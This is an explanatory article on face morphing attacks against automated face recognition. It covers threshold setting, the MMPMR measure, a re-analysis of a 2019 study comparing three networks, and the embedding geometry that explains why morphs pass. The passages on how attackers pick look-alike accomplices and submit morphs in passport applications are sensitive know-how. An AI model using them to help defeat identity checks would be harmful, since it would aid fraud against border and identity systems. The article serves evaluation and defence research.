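# Why equally accurate face recognition networks can differ in their vulnerability to face morphing

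## How a face comparator decides, and how a morph gets past it

Face morphing blends photographs of two people into one portrait that resembles both. Film-makers and graphics researchers used it long before anyone thought of it as an attack. It became a security problem once border gates, banks and building entrances began relying on software to check faces, because a morphed portrait can let both people use one identity.

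The software in such a check is a face comparator. It uses a neural network and a measure of distance to score how similar the faces in two images are. An automated border gate reads the portrait from the passport's chip and takes a live photograph of the traveller, and the comparator's output determines whether the two images are treated as the same person. Laboratories routinely measure how often comparators make mistakes on ordinary photographs. The first thorough test of commercial comparators with morphs came in 2014, and it is not obvious how their error rates on ordinary photographs relate to their results on morphs.

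### From two photographs to one angle

*Multiple-Identity Image Attacks Against Face-based Identity Verification* (Andrews, Tanay and Griffin, 2019) describes each step of a comparison for the three research networks it studied. The software first finds the face in each image and marks 68 points around the eyes, nose, mouth and jaw. It then uses these points to shift, rotate and scale the image so that the face is centred, the eyes are level and all faces are about the same size. This alignment removes differences in framing, which are unrelated to identity. The result is a colour image of each face, 128 by 128 pixels in size.

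The network turns those pixels into an embedding, a list of 128 or 256 numbers. Developers train it to name the person in each photograph from a fixed list of people (80,013 of them for one of the three networks). A traveller at a border gate is almost certainly not on that list, so the software instead uses the output of the layer just before the naming step. That output tends to be similar for two photographs of the same person, even if that person never appeared in the training data. The software scales the output to length one, so every embedding is a point on the surface of a sphere of radius one in 128 or 256 dimensions.

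The distance between two faces is the angle between their points, as measured from the centre of the sphere. For embeddings $\mathbf{p}$ and $\mathbf{q}$ it is

$$\theta = \arccos(\mathbf{p}\cdot\mathbf{q}),$$

which runs from 0° for identical embeddings to 180° for opposite ones. In the networks that Andrews and colleagues examined, photographs of different people lay around 90° apart and photographs of the same person roughly 40° to 60° apart. Even two honest pictures of one face are thus a long way from coinciding.

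Many products report a similarity score instead, where a higher number means more alike. A common choice is the cosine of the angle, which is 1 for identical embeddings and 0 for embeddings at a right angle. The test is the same except that the score has to exceed the threshold for the answer to be "same person", whereas an angle has to fall below it.

### Setting the threshold

Two images of the same person form a mated pair, and images of two different people form a non-mated pair. NIST, the US standards institute, defines the false match rate (FMR) as how often non-mated pairs score at or above a fixed threshold. The false non-match rate (FNMR) is how often mated pairs score below it. Lowering the threshold reduces the FNMR but raises the FMR.

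Some papers use "false acceptance rate" for the FMR and "true acceptance rate" for one minus the FNMR. Biometric Update's *Standard biometrics vocabulary matters, ISO standard update coming* explains that these older terms are ambiguous, because a false match leads to a rejection when someone truthfully claims *not* to be in a database.

Suppose a laboratory has 10,000 non-mated pairs and wants to set a threshold that gives an FMR of 0.1%. It can accept 10 of the pairs, so it computes the angle for each pair, sorts the angles from smallest to largest and puts the threshold between the tenth and the eleventh. If those two angles are 66.8° and 67.2°, the threshold can be 67°. The laboratory then runs 1,000 mated pairs through the same comparator. If 40 of them have angles above 67°, the FNMR is 4%.

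The laboratory now tests a second comparator on the same photographs. This network spreads faces over its sphere differently, and the tenth and eleventh smallest angles between non-mated pairs fall on either side of 72°. A threshold of 72° therefore lets through exactly as many non-mated pairs as 67° did for the first comparator. The thresholds themselves cannot be compared across networks, and the laboratory has set the FMRs equal, so the comparison rests on FNMR. If only 25 mated pairs lie beyond 72°, the second comparator's FNMR is 2.5%. A buyer would prefer it because it turns away fewer honest travellers for the same protection against ordinary impostors.

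NIST's public test of one-to-one comparators works this way. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*, from March 2026, counts more than 350 algorithms in the test and gives results as FNMR at an FMR of one in a million. At that setting, an algorithm from the company Iris ID wrongly rejected 1.08% of mated pairs in a category of border photographs and ranked 112th.

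European border rules have the same form. Frontex, the EU's border agency, asked for an FMR of 0.1% or less at automated gates, with no more than 5% of genuine travellers rejected at that setting, in its *Best Practice Technical Guidelines for Automated Border Control (ABC) Systems* (2015). Much of the research on morphing uses the 0.1% figure. The newer Entry/Exit System records travellers from outside the EU. The European Commission's *Implementing Decision (EU) 2019/329* (2019) sets a stricter standard for its central system, an FNMR under 1% at an FMR of 0.05%. Apila (2026), in *On the Use of Synthetic Data for Threshold Calibration in Face Recognition*, considers the two Frontex figures out of line with what modern systems achieve.

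A stated FMR applies only to a particular comparator on a particular set of photographs. Apila set the threshold of one network, EdgeFace, for an FMR of 0.1% on two collections of computer-generated faces. The resulting cosine thresholds were 0.492, an angle of about 60°, and 0.640, about 50°. On a third collection, of real frontal portraits taken under controlled conditions, the stricter threshold of 0.640 rejected 0.329% of mated pairs and the 0.492 threshold rejected none. The FMR on these portraits was 0.0007% or less at both thresholds, far below the 0.1% they were set for. Frontex had already advised agencies not to rely on the supplier's figures or standard configuration alone, and to use at least 30,000 non-mated comparisons when measuring an FMR of 0.1%. At that rate, 30,000 comparisons produce about 30 false matches from which to set the threshold. Two comparators have "the same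 FMR" in a useful sense only if a tester sets both thresholds on the same photographs.

### One passport, two holders

Morphing attacks usually target the passport application. A wanted person who cannot travel under their own name finds an accomplice with a clean record who looks somewhat like them, and they blend their portraits. The accomplice applies for a passport with the morph as the photograph, and an official who finds it a fair likeness issues the document. Both the accomplice and the wanted person then match the passport. Ferrara and Franco (2022), in *Morph Creation and Vulnerability of Face Recognition Systems to Morphing*, stress that the passport is genuine and has not been altered since it was issued, so it passes every optical and electronic check at the gate.

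An attacker can submit a morph where applicants supply their own photograph. The University of Bologna's *Face Morphing* page lists British passport renewal and New Zealand visa applications as procedures that accept an uploaded image, and says that most European countries accept a printed one. Printing and scanning help the attacker because they remove fine traces of the blending.

An attack has to fool both the official and the software. Officials often make mistakes. According to the EINSTEIN Consortium's *The Morphing Attack* (2026), a summary from an EU-funded research project, border guards averaged about 64.7% accuracy when they had a trusted live photograph to compare with the document image, and specialists in face comparison averaged 72.6%. The attackers can also give the accomplice, whom the official will see, a larger share of the blend, but the software is then less likely to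 match the morph to both people. Ferrara and Franco tested both kinds of morph on three commercial comparators, which on average accepted 79.5% of the even blends as both people, but only 31.9% of the morphs in which one person's share was 30%.

Ferrara, Franco and Maltoni first demonstrated the attack on commercial software in *The Magic Passport* (2014). They warped and blended pairs of portraits, retouched the results by hand, and showed that two commercially available systems were vulnerable to these images. A 2009 draft ISO standard, quoted on Christoph Busch's *Project Sponsors* page, had already listed morphed facial images among the things someone might plant in a reference database. In 2022, Ferrara and Franco reported that government agencies had found a few real attempts. How many have succeeded is very hard to estimate, because a successful attack goes unnoticed.

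In a later survey, *Face Recognition Systems under Morphing Attacks*, Scherhag, Rathgeb and colleagues used a commercial comparator whose default threshold of 0.5 corresponds to an FMR of 0.1%. The two contributors scored 0.03 against each other, so the comparator correctly separated them. Their morph scored between 0.75 and 0.94 against several photographs of each, well above the threshold for both people.

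### Counting the morphs that succeed

A morphing attack succeeds only if the morph matches both the accomplice and the wanted person, so the larger of the two angles must be no greater than the threshold. The first comparator from the invented example has a threshold of 67°. A morph at 52° from one contributor's live photograph and 63° from the other's succeeds, but a morph at 45° and 70° fails, although its average angle is the same.

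Scherhag, Nautsch and colleagues (2017), in *Biometric Systems under Morphing Attacks*, turned this condition into the measure that most later work uses, the mated morph presentation match rate (MMPMR). It is the share of morphs that a comparator accepts as all of their contributors, of whom there are normally two. For similarity scores the definition is

$$\mathrm{MMPMR}(\tau) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\Big[\min_{n} S_m^{\,n} > \tau\Big],$$

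where $M$ is the number of morphs, $S_m^{\,n}$ is the score of morph $m$ against a live photograph of its contributor $n$, and $\tau$ is the threshold. The bracket counts as 1 when the lowest score clears the threshold and as 0 otherwise. If 700 out of 1,000 morphs pass for both people, the MMPMR is 70%.

The live photographs must not be the ones used to make the morph, because reusing those would make the attack look easier than it is. Scherhag and colleagues point out that it would ignore how a person's appearance varies from one picture to the next.

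MMPMR depends on the threshold, so it is hard to interpret without the corresponding FMR. Researchers still report the two together. For example, *Printed and Scanned* (2026) gives MMPMR at FMRs of 1% and 0.1%, with thresholds set on a standard collection of ordinary photographs. The ISO standard on morphing now recommends a broader measure, Morphing Attack Potential, which also accounts for repeated attempts and several comparators at once, as *Arc2Morph* (2026) explains. All of these figures describe the comparator alone, without separate software for detecting morphs.

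The meaning of an MMPMR depends on how the tester made the morphs. To make a landmark morph, a program marks matching points on two photographs, warps each face towards the average position of the points and blends the colours, all without using a comparator. To make an embedding-based morph, the tester takes a point between the two people's embeddings from a comparator, and a second network generates a face to fit that point. The tester can therefore try the same landmark morphs on any number of comparators without favouring one, but a high MMPMR on embedding-based morphs may be specific to the comparator that supplied the embeddings. Andrews and colleagues found that embedding-based morphs can also succeed against other comparators, although Scherhag and colleagues thought in their survey that a face rebuilt from averaged embeddings would most likely work only against the system it came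 from.

Ferrara and Franco tested three commercial comparators on landmark morphs. All three were among the top performers in NIST's test, and each ran at the threshold its documentation gave for an FMR of 0.1%. Their MMPMRs were 99.1%, 94.3% and 84.8% on one set of 2,175 morphs, and 69.1%, 50.8% and 46.4% on a harder set with live photographs taken under simulated gate conditions. These large gaps have more than one possible explanation. The suppliers chose the thresholds, so the true FMRs may have differed, and Ferrara and Franco did not report each product's FNMR. The product that accepted the most morphs may simply have had the loosest threshold. A cleaner comparison would test whether comparators with the same FMR and the same FNMR on the same photographs also have the same MMPMR.

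## The 2019 experiment: three networks with similar accuracy and different vulnerability

Andrews and colleagues came close to making that comparison in 2019, although they had other aims. They wanted to explain why morphs are possible and to find out whether a morph made with one comparator also works against another. To do this, they ran the same morphs through three research networks that they had already found to have similar error rates on ordinary photographs. The networks accepted very different shares of the morphs. They discuss this difference in only a few sentences.

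### The three networks

SENet128 and SENet256 began as one network. It had 50 layers and included squeeze-and-excitation blocks, small units that strengthen or weaken each channel of a layer's output depending on the other channels. Its developers at the University of Oxford trained it on MS-Celeb-1M, a collection of about 10 million web images of 100,000 celebrities, and then on the 8,631 people in the training part of another collection, VGGFace2. They then made two versions, one with a new final layer that outputs 128 numbers and the other with one that outputs 256. They trained both versions a final time on the same 8,631 people, allowing every weight to change. The two networks therefore differ at every layer, although they were trained on the same photographs and were a single network for most of that training.

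LtNet256 comes from a separate design, Light CNN, which Wu, He and colleagues (2015), in *A Light CNN for Deep Face Representation with Noisy Labels*, designed to be small and to cope with mislabelled training images. LtNet256 has 29 layers. Light CNN compares a layer's outputs in pairs and passes on the larger of the two, whereas most networks of the period passed on every positive output. LtNet256 was trained on MS-Celeb-1M and on CASIA-WebFace, an older collection of about 10,500 people, but not on VGGFace2, which has an average of 363 pictures of each person against 81 in MS-Celeb-1M, according to Cao, Shen and colleagues (2017), in *VGGFace2*.

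The developers also prepared their images differently. Wu and colleagues trained on grey-scale faces of 128 by 128 pixels, and Cao and colleagues on crops of 224 by 224 pixels, mostly in colour. Andrews and colleagues reduced every face to 128 by 128 pixels for all three networks. This is the size LtNet256 was trained on, so the two SENets may have performed somewhat below their best.

### Photographs for the thresholds, photographs for the attack

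Andrews and colleagues measured ordinary accuracy on images of the 500 people in VGGFace2's test set. After they discarded images in which their software found no face, about 152,000 remained. These are web photographs that vary widely in pose, lighting, age and picture quality. The researchers compared every image with every other, more than 11 billion pairs in all, and calculated the angles that give each network an FMR of 0.001%, 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% and 10%. They concentrated on 0.1%, the Frontex figure.

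The morphs came from Color FERET, a collection of portraits taken in 15 sessions between 1993 and 1996 under partly controlled conditions. Andrews and colleagues kept only frontal portraits, two for each of 993 people. They used one to make morphs and the other in place of the live photograph at the gate. Two pictures of the same person are much more alike in this collection than in VGGFace2, which makes the attacker's task easier.

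The researchers randomly chose 10,000 of the roughly 490,000 possible pairs of people and made a morph of each. They did not match the pairs for appearance, so some morphs combined a man with a woman, or people of different ethnic backgrounds. The success rates below are MMPMRs.

### Accuracy beside vulnerability

The table gives, as percentages, each network's true acceptance rate on VGGFace2 (one minus the FNMR) and the share of landmark morphs it accepted at the same threshold.

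| FMR | True acceptance: SENet128 | SENet256 | LtNet256 | Landmark morphs accepted: SENet128 | SENet256 | LtNet256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 52.8 | 49.7 | 61.4 | 3.6 | 4.9 | 19.7 |
| 0.01 | 70.4 | 68.3 | 75.2 | 14.8 | 18.9 | 42.8 |
| 0.1 | 83.0 | 81.9 | 84.4 | 37.2 | 44.0 | 66.4 |
| 1 | 91.8 | 91.1 | 91.1 | 68.3 | 74.1 | 85.7 |
| 10 | 97.2 | 96.5 | 95.8 | 93.0 | 93.7 | 97.0 |

At an FMR of 0.1%, the three networks' true acceptance rates differ by at most 2.5 percentage points. The share of morphs they accept ranges from just over a third for SENet128 to two-thirds for LtNet256, a difference of 29 points. (The paper's discussion gives 40% for SENet256, but its table gives 44.0%.) Each person contributed to about 20 of the 10,000 morphs, so the results are less certain than they would be with 10,000 independent morphs, but this is very unlikely to explain such a large difference.

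The row for an FMR of 1% gives the most direct comparison, although the paper does not discuss it. At that FMR, SENet256 and LtNet256 had the same true acceptance rate, 91.1%, on the same photographs, but LtNet256 accepted 85.7% of the landmark morphs and SENet256 accepted 74.1%.

At an FMR of 0.01%, LtNet256 accepted 42.8% of the landmark morphs, about as many as SENet256 accepted at 0.1%. An operator would therefore have to lower LtNet256's FMR from 0.1% to 0.01% to match SENet256's resistance to these morphs. That would raise the share of mated pairs that LtNet256 wrongly rejects from 15.6% to 24.8%, whereas SENet256 wrongly rejects 18.1% at an FMR of 0.1%.

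The difference almost disappears at a very loose threshold (an FMR of 10%), because all three networks then accept nearly every morph.

The absolute figures reflect the networks of that time. At an FMR of 0.1%, all three rejected more than 15% of mated pairs, compared with the 5% Frontex allows. However, these web photographs are harder to match than passport portraits.

### Why the landmark morphs matter most

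The program that made the landmark morphs used none of the three networks, and all three compared the same 10,000 images with the same live photographs. The gap therefore cannot come from morphs tuned to one network. Andrews and colleagues attribute it to "hidden differences in the vulnerability of the networks", and note that these differences do not show in the results on normal data.

Landmark morphs also have flaws. Where the facial points did not line up exactly, the blend left a faint double outline called ghosting. Andrews and colleagues do not know how much such flaws lowered the success rates. LtNet256 may have accepted more morphs because it places a blended face closer to both contributors, or because ghosting disturbs it less than it disturbs the SENets. The reason does not matter to a gate operator facing these particular morphs, but it would matter if attackers learned to make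 cleaner ones, because any advantage the SENets owe to ghosting would then shrink.

The paper's geometric explanation is that morphs succeed because a point midway between two people's embeddings usually lies within the threshold of both. This applies to all three networks, so it does not explain why their vulnerability differs.

### When the morphs are tuned to one network

Andrews and colleagues also made embedding-based morphs of the same 10,000 pairs. They trained a second network on about 69,000 portraits from the photo-sharing site Flickr to turn a SENet128 embedding back into a face, then gave it the midpoint between the two SENet128 embeddings in each pair. The third attack used unaltered photographs. For each pair, they searched 2.8 million VGGFace2 training photographs for the real face closest to both people, again as measured by SENet128. The results below are the percentages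 of attacks that succeeded at an FMR of 0.1%.

| Attack | SENet128 | SENet256 | LtNet256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark morph | 37.2 | 44.0 | 66.4 |
| Embedding-based morph, tuned to SENet128 | 76.9 | 71.0 | 54.2 |
| Real face found by search with SENet128 | 8.6 | 3.8 | 1.4 |

The ranking reverses with embedding-based morphs. SENet128, which resisted landmark morphs best, did worst, and LtNet256 did best. The order is the same at the other four thresholds. At an FMR of 0.001%, for example, embedding-based morphs succeeded in 10.6% of cases against SENet128, 8.0% against the third network and 4.4% against LtNet256.

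A single figure for a network's vulnerability would therefore mislead, because SENet128 was the least vulnerable to landmark morphs and LtNet256 was the least vulnerable to embedding-based ones. The embedding-based test was unequal, since SENet128 faced morphs built from its own embeddings, while Andrews and colleagues made none from LtNet256's. If they had, the morphs' success rate against LtNet256 might well have risen from 54.2% to above the 66.4% for landmark morphs. A fair comparison would need morphs tuned to each network and tested on all three, which would give nine results instead of the paper's three.

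The embedding-based morphs also worked against other networks, although Scherhag and colleagues had expected them to work only against the system that supplied the embeddings. The morphs' success rate fell by about six percentage points against SENet256, which was developed in much the same way as SENet128, and they still succeeded more than half the time against LtNet256.

Andrews and colleagues attribute this to agreement between the networks. For mated pairs, the two SENets' angles have a correlation of 0.94, and LtNet256's angles correlate with theirs at 0.88 to 0.89. For non-mated pairs, the correlation is 0.69 between the SENets and about 0.48 between LtNet256 and either SENet. So if a face's embedding is close to a person's in one network, it is likely to be close in another. The researchers conclude that denying attackers access to a comparator is not enough to protect it.

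The paper describes LtNet256 as having a different architecture and different training data, but the training data was only partly different, because all three networks learned from MS-Celeb-1M. A commercial comparator trained on a company's own photographs might agree less with SENet128, and the morphs might then transfer to it less well. The experiment shows that morphs can transfer between separately developed networks, but gives little idea of how often they would.

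The search for real faces was a weak attack, succeeding in fewer than one case in ten even with 2.8 million faces to choose from. Andrews and colleagues estimate that an attacker would need about a billion faces to reach a 50% success rate. The attack still appeals to attackers because it uses an unaltered photograph, which contains no manipulation to detect.

### A more suitable accomplice

Real attackers would not pick an accomplice at random. To see how much a better choice helps, Andrews and colleagues ranked their pairs by the angle SENet256 measured between the two people's portraits, and looked only at the more similar half. About 77% of landmark morphs in that half succeeded against LtNet256, compared with 66% for all pairs, which implies a rate of about 56% in the less similar half.

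An attacker could choose accomplices this way without access to the comparator at the gate, since one network's measure of similarity was good enough to choose them for an attack on another. Counting half the population as look-alikes is very generous, and a stricter choice would presumably raise the rate further, so the results for random pairs understate what a patient attacker could achieve. The paper gives this breakdown only for LtNet256, so it is unknown whether LtNet256 and the SENets would differ as much on look-alikes. The gap could narrow if all three accepted most of those morphs, as happened at the loosest threshold.

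### Was the accuracy really the same?

The three networks were similarly accurate on VGGFace2, but which one was most accurate depended on the threshold. LtNet256 had a clear lead at the strictest setting, where it accepted 61.4% of mated pairs, against 52.8% for SENet128 and 49.7% for SENet256. However, it had the lowest area under the curve, which covers all thresholds and is the probability that a random mated pair has a smaller angle than a random non-mated pair. The area was 98.8% for SENet128, 98.4% for SENet256 and 98.1% for LtNet256.

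The same pattern appears with other photographs. Wu and colleagues compared an earlier 29-layer Light CNN with a SENet from the VGGFace2 project on the IJB-B benchmark. At an FMR of 0.01%, the Light CNN accepted 87.7% of mated pairs and the SENet 83.1%. At an FMR of 1%, the SENet accepted slightly more, 95.6% against 95.3%.

The strictest row of the accuracy table, for an FMR of 0.001%, deserves some caution. It is based on billions of image pairs but only 500 people, who form 124,750 different pairs of people. Dai, Taha and colleagues (2026), in *Contamination at the Operating Point*, calculate that a test needs at least 1,415 people to measure an FMR of 0.001%, even by a lenient rule that requires only ten false matches between different pairs of people. The minimum for 0.01% is 448, so the other rows are more reliable.

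Greater accuracy alone does not seem to explain why LtNet256 accepts more morphs. A network that is good at recognising a person in a poor photograph might also recognise that person in a blend, and the results at strict thresholds are consistent with this. The results at looser thresholds are not, because LtNet256 is level with SENet256 on accuracy at an FMR of 1%, and at 10% it is the least accurate of the three networks but still accepts the most landmark morphs. At every threshold, SENet128 is also more accurate than SENet256 but accepts fewer landmark morphs.

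### Were the thresholds equally strict?

The thresholds raise a more serious doubt. Andrews and colleagues set each threshold angle using web photographs from VGGFace2, then applied it to the controlled portraits of Color FERET. The FMR at a given angle can differ between the two collections, and the difference may vary by network. If LtNet256 ended up with a looser threshold than the SENets on Color FERET, it would accept more landmark morphs without being any more susceptible to them.

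LtNet256 accepts as few landmark morphs as SENet256 only at its threshold for an FMR of 0.01%. For the thresholds to explain the whole gap between the two networks, the move to Color FERET would have to raise LtNet256's FMR about ten times as much as SENet256's.

*Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* (2026), a study of tools that alter photographs to defeat face recognition, gives a rough idea of how much such shifts vary between networks. Several networks in the study ran at thresholds taken from earlier work, which should have given an FMR of 1%. The actual FMR was 0.79% to 2.04% on aligned faces, 2.32% to 5.36% on whole images, and 1.5% to 8.9% on whole images from a second collection. In each case, the highest FMR was roughly two to six times the lowest. A tenfold difference between LtNet256 and SENet256 would be unusually large, but a smaller one could easily account for part of the gap.

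LtNet256's threshold is also suspect because the network may have trained on some of the 500 test people. Andrews and colleagues state that none of the networks had. But all three had trained on MS-Celeb-1M, and Cao and colleagues report removing from it only the people who also appear in the IJB benchmarks. Dai and colleagues cite work by Dulhanty and Wong that found people from VGGFace2 on the name list of a cleaned version of MS-Celeb-1M.

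Such overlap between training and test data affects the threshold because training pushes the people in the training data apart. Fewer non-mated pairs among them score as similar, so a threshold set to a given FMR on these people is too loose for others. For one network, Dai and colleagues removed the overlapping people from the test data and found that the FNMR rose 3.6-fold at an FMR of 0.01% and 13.9-fold at one in a million. The size of the error depended on the training data and did not cancel out between networks. In the 2019 experiment, it may have been larger for LtNet256, which was trained on MS-Celeb-1M but, unlike the SENets, was not then trained on another collection. This is conjecture, but it would make LtNet256 look both more accurate at strict thresholds and more vulnerable to morphs of people outside its training data.

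Setting new thresholds on the photographs used in the attack would separate the two explanations without requiring new morphs. Comparing each of the 993 reference portraits in Color FERET with the live photographs of the other 992 people gives about 985,000 non-mated pairs. A tester could use these pairs to set each network's threshold at an FMR of 0.1%, which would rest on nearly 1,000 false matches, and then recount the accepted landmark morphs. If LtNet256 still accepted far more than the SENets, the networks would really differ in vulnerability. If the gap closed, the old thresholds would have caused it. The 993 mated pairs would also give each network's FNMR on the same photographs. The paper reports neither figure.

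### Three networks and one training run each

Even if the gap survived that check, the experiment could not identify its cause, because LtNet256 differs from the SENets in both architecture and training data. The two SENets are too closely related to count as independent cases. Their embeddings differ in length, and the SENet with 256 numbers accepted 44.0% of landmark morphs, compared with 37.2% for the one with 128. This difference might be due to embedding length or to chance variation from the last round of training.

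Andrews and colleagues used published networks unchanged and had no repeated training runs to compare. Two copies of LtNet256, trained on the same data from different random starting weights, might also differ in how many morphs they accept, but we can't tell from this experiment by how much. The researchers don't identify why the networks differ in vulnerability, and say only that understanding the cause may guide the design of better comparators. Finding it would require training each design several times and changing the architecture and the data one at a time.

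## Why error rates on normal photographs do not determine vulnerability

The false match rate (FMR) and false non-match rate (FNMR) do not involve morphs or show how far pairs of ordinary photographs lie from the threshold. Two comparators can therefore have the same rates but differ in how readily they match a morph to both of the people blended into it. The geometry of the embeddings determines this difference, and a tester can work out part of that geometry from ordinary photographs alone.

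### The point midway between two people

Let $\mathbf{p}$ and $\mathbf{q}$ be the embeddings of the two portraits that go into a morph, with an angle $\theta$ between them. The best position for the morph is the point on the sphere halfway between them. Adding the two embeddings gives a vector in the right direction, and dividing it by its length brings it back to the surface:

$$\mathbf{m} = \frac{\mathbf{p}+\mathbf{q}}{\lVert\mathbf{p}+\mathbf{q}\rVert}.$$

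The length of the sum is $\sqrt{2+2\cos\theta}$, which equals $2\cos(\theta/2)$. The cosine of the angle between the morph and the first portrait is then

$$\mathbf{p}\cdot\mathbf{m} = \frac{1+\cos\theta}{2\cos(\theta/2)} = \cos(\theta/2).$$

The ideal morph therefore lies at an angle of $\theta/2$ from $\mathbf{p}$ and, by symmetry, from $\mathbf{q}$. No point on the sphere is closer to both, because the angles from any point to $\mathbf{p}$ and $\mathbf{q}$ add up to at least $\theta$, so the larger of them is at least $\theta/2$.

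In the networks that Andrews and colleagues studied, portraits of different people are about 90° apart, so the ideal morph is about 45° from each contributor's portrait. That is about as close as another photograph of the same person, which is typically 40° to 60° away.

### What the live photograph adds

The gate compares the morph with a new photograph, which differs from the portrait in lighting, expression, hairstyle and age. If $\mathbf{p}'$ is the embedding of the first person's live photograph, its similarity to the ideal morph is

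$$\mathbf{p}'\cdot\mathbf{m} = \frac{\mathbf{p}'\cdot\mathbf{p}+\mathbf{p}'\cdot\mathbf{q}}{2\cos(\theta/2)}.$$

Suppose the contributors are 90° apart and the live photograph is also at 90° to the other person's portrait. The second term in the numerator is then zero. If the live photograph is at an angle $\alpha$ to the person's own portrait, the cosine of its angle to the morph is $\cos\alpha/\sqrt{2}$. The morph is 48° from the live photograph when $\alpha$ is 20°, 57° when it is 40°, and 69° when it is 60°. At the 67° threshold in the first section's invented example, the ideal morph would match any contributor whose live photograph was within about 56° of their portrait.

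Andrews and colleagues measured this effect without making any morphs. They calculated the midpoint between the embeddings of two people's reference photographs, which represents an ideal morph, and compared it with the embedding of a different photograph of each person. At the threshold for a false match rate of 0.1%, about 95% of ideal morphs would pass on the controlled portraits of Color FERET, compared with about 40% on the varied web photographs of VGGFace2.

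Poor photographs reduce the attacker's success rate more because both people must match the morph. If the two contributors' chances were independent, a success rate of 40% for the pair would correspond to about 63% for each person. A border gate probably falls between the two collections, because passport portraits are taken under controlled conditions but the traveller may have aged several years since.

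### Why the threshold leaves so much room

Most pairs of different people lie close to 90° apart, so a morph at half that angle passes easily. Training helps produce this separation. *Attributes Shape the Embedding Space of Face Recognition Models* (2025) explains that training pulls embeddings of the same person together and pushes them away from everyone else's.

A sphere with many dimensions also has plenty of room for points at right angles to one another. To see how tightly the angles cluster, take two random points on a sphere in $d$ dimensions and rotate the sphere until the first point lies on the first axis. The cosine of the angle between the points is then just the first coordinate of the second point. The squares of that point's $d$ coordinates add up to 1, and all the coordinates behave alike, so the average square of each is $1/d$. The average coordinate is zero, so the standard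 deviation is $1/\sqrt{d}$. Close to 90°, a small change in the angle, measured in radians, changes the cosine by almost the same amount. The angles therefore have a standard deviation of

$$\sigma \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}\ \text{radians} \approx \frac{57.3^\circ}{\sqrt{d}},$$

or about 5.1° in 128 dimensions and 3.6° in 256.

Andrews and colleagues give the standard deviation of the angles between random points as $1/d$ radians, which would be less than half a degree in 128 dimensions. They also report that the spread in their three networks was about twice the value for random points. The 128-number network would then have a standard deviation of about 0.9° and a threshold near 87° for an FMR of 0.1%. Almost every mated pair would pass at that threshold, yet all three networks rejected more than 15% of them. If only the exponent is wrong and the formula should be $1/\sqrt{d}$, the real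 spread would be about 10° in 128 dimensions and 7° in 256.

The threshold depends on the lower tail of these angles, which comes from the rare pairs of different people whose faces the network maps close together. Apila makes the same point about low FMRs in general. If the angles follow a normal curve, the threshold for an FMR of 0.1% is 3.09 standard deviations below the mean. That is about 74° for a standard deviation of 5.1° and about 59° for one of 10°. Both are well above the 45° of an ideal morph.

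A much stricter FMR doesn't remove the problem. At an FMR of one in a million, the threshold for the narrower spread would still be about 66°. The standard deviation would have to be almost 15° to bring the 0.1% threshold below 45°, and the comparator would then reject a large share of mated pairs.

### Predicting morph scores from ordinary scores

If morphs usually land between their contributors, ordinary scores should give some idea of how many would pass. In 2018, Gomez-Barrero, Rathgeb and colleagues, in *Predicting the Vulnerability of Biometric Systems to Attacks*, proposed a way to estimate this. Let $s$ be the similarity score between the two contributors and $m$ the average score between photographs of the same person, taken over those two people. Their estimate of the morph's score against either contributor is the average of the two, so they predict success when

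$$\frac{s+m}{2} > \tau, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad s > 2\tau - m,$$

where $\tau$ is the threshold. The calculation uses only mated and non-mated scores, which a laboratory has to compute anyway to set the threshold. It assumes that both people contribute equally and that scores change roughly in proportion as the face changes.

The researchers tested the method on OpenFace, a face comparator, and on an iris comparator. OpenFace's threshold for an FMR of 0.1% was 0.90 and its average mated score was 0.92, so a typical pair of contributors would have to score above 0.88 against each other for their morph to succeed. Pairs of different people scored 0.56 on average, so the method predicted very few successes. The researchers then made 8,853 landmark morphs from images of 136 people, and 34,410 iris morphs by combining rows from two people's iris codes. The table gives the percentages of successful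 attacks.

| | Predicted | Measured, each combination of live images counted separately | Measured, best attempt by each person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 0.27 | 2.45 | 9.58 |
| Iris | 2.68 | 0.42 | 1.95 |

Gomez-Barrero and colleagues compare their predictions with the last column, where a morph succeeds if each contributor matches it at least once in several attempts. The iris prediction was fairly close to this measured rate, but for faces the measured rate was about 35 times the prediction. Part of the error for faces comes from the repeated attempts, which the formula leaves out. Without repeated attempts, the measured rate for faces was still nine times the prediction, and the iris prediction was more than six times the measured rate.

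For faces, the researchers blended the pixels and then passed the result through a network that reduced it to 128 numbers. They think this compression moved the morph closer to both contributors. The iris morphs instead took half their features directly from each person, as the formula assumes.

Another possible reason is geometric. For cosine scores, $(s+m)/2$ is close to the similarity to the midpoint before it is scaled to length one. Scaling divides the score by $\cos(\theta/2)$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the two people, and so raises it by about 41% when they are 90° apart. OpenFace's scores in this study came from a further classifier and ran from 0 to 1, so this correction does not directly apply to them. A tester using plain cosines should include it when estimating the score of an ideal morph.

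The prediction improved somewhat for look-alikes. Among the more similar half of the face pairs, the measured rate was 15.25% and the predicted rate was 0.84%, so the prediction was too low by a factor of 18, down from 35. The study tested only one weak face network, with an FNMR of 30.53%. It therefore gives no evidence on whether the method would rank several networks correctly, which a buyer choosing between them would need to know.

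### Two comparators with the same error rates

Even so, the full range of ordinary scores contains information that a single FMR and FNMR leave out. In an invented example, comparators A and B have normally distributed angles with the means and standard deviations shown. A tester sets both thresholds for an FMR of 0.1% and runs the same morphs, made from look-alike pairs, through both comparators. The larger of each morph's two angles, which decides whether the morph succeeds, has the same distribution in both.

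| | Comparator A | Comparator B |
|---|---|---|
| Non-mated angles: mean, standard deviation | 90°, 5° | 90°, 8° |
| Mated angles: mean, standard deviation | 55°, 12° | 45.7°, 12° |
| Threshold at an FMR of 0.1% | 74.5° | 65.3° |
| Mated pairs accepted | 95% | 95% |
| Larger morph angle: mean, standard deviation | 70°, 6° | 70°, 6° |
| Morphs accepted | 78% | 22% |

The FMR and FNMR alone don't distinguish A from B, although A is more vulnerable to morphing. The angles between photographs of different people cluster more tightly around 90° in A, so its threshold can be higher for the same FMR, and it accepts most of the morphs because they fall below that threshold. B needs a lower threshold, but it places photographs of the same person closer together, so it doesn't reject more honest travellers.

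Testing at several FMRs would reveal a difference between A and B. At an FMR of 0.01%, A accepts 91% of mated pairs and B accepts 89%. At 1%, A accepts 97% and B accepts 98%. A loses fewer mated pairs than B as the FMR becomes stricter because its non-mated spread is smaller relative to its mated spread. The ratio is 0.42 for A and 0.67 for B.

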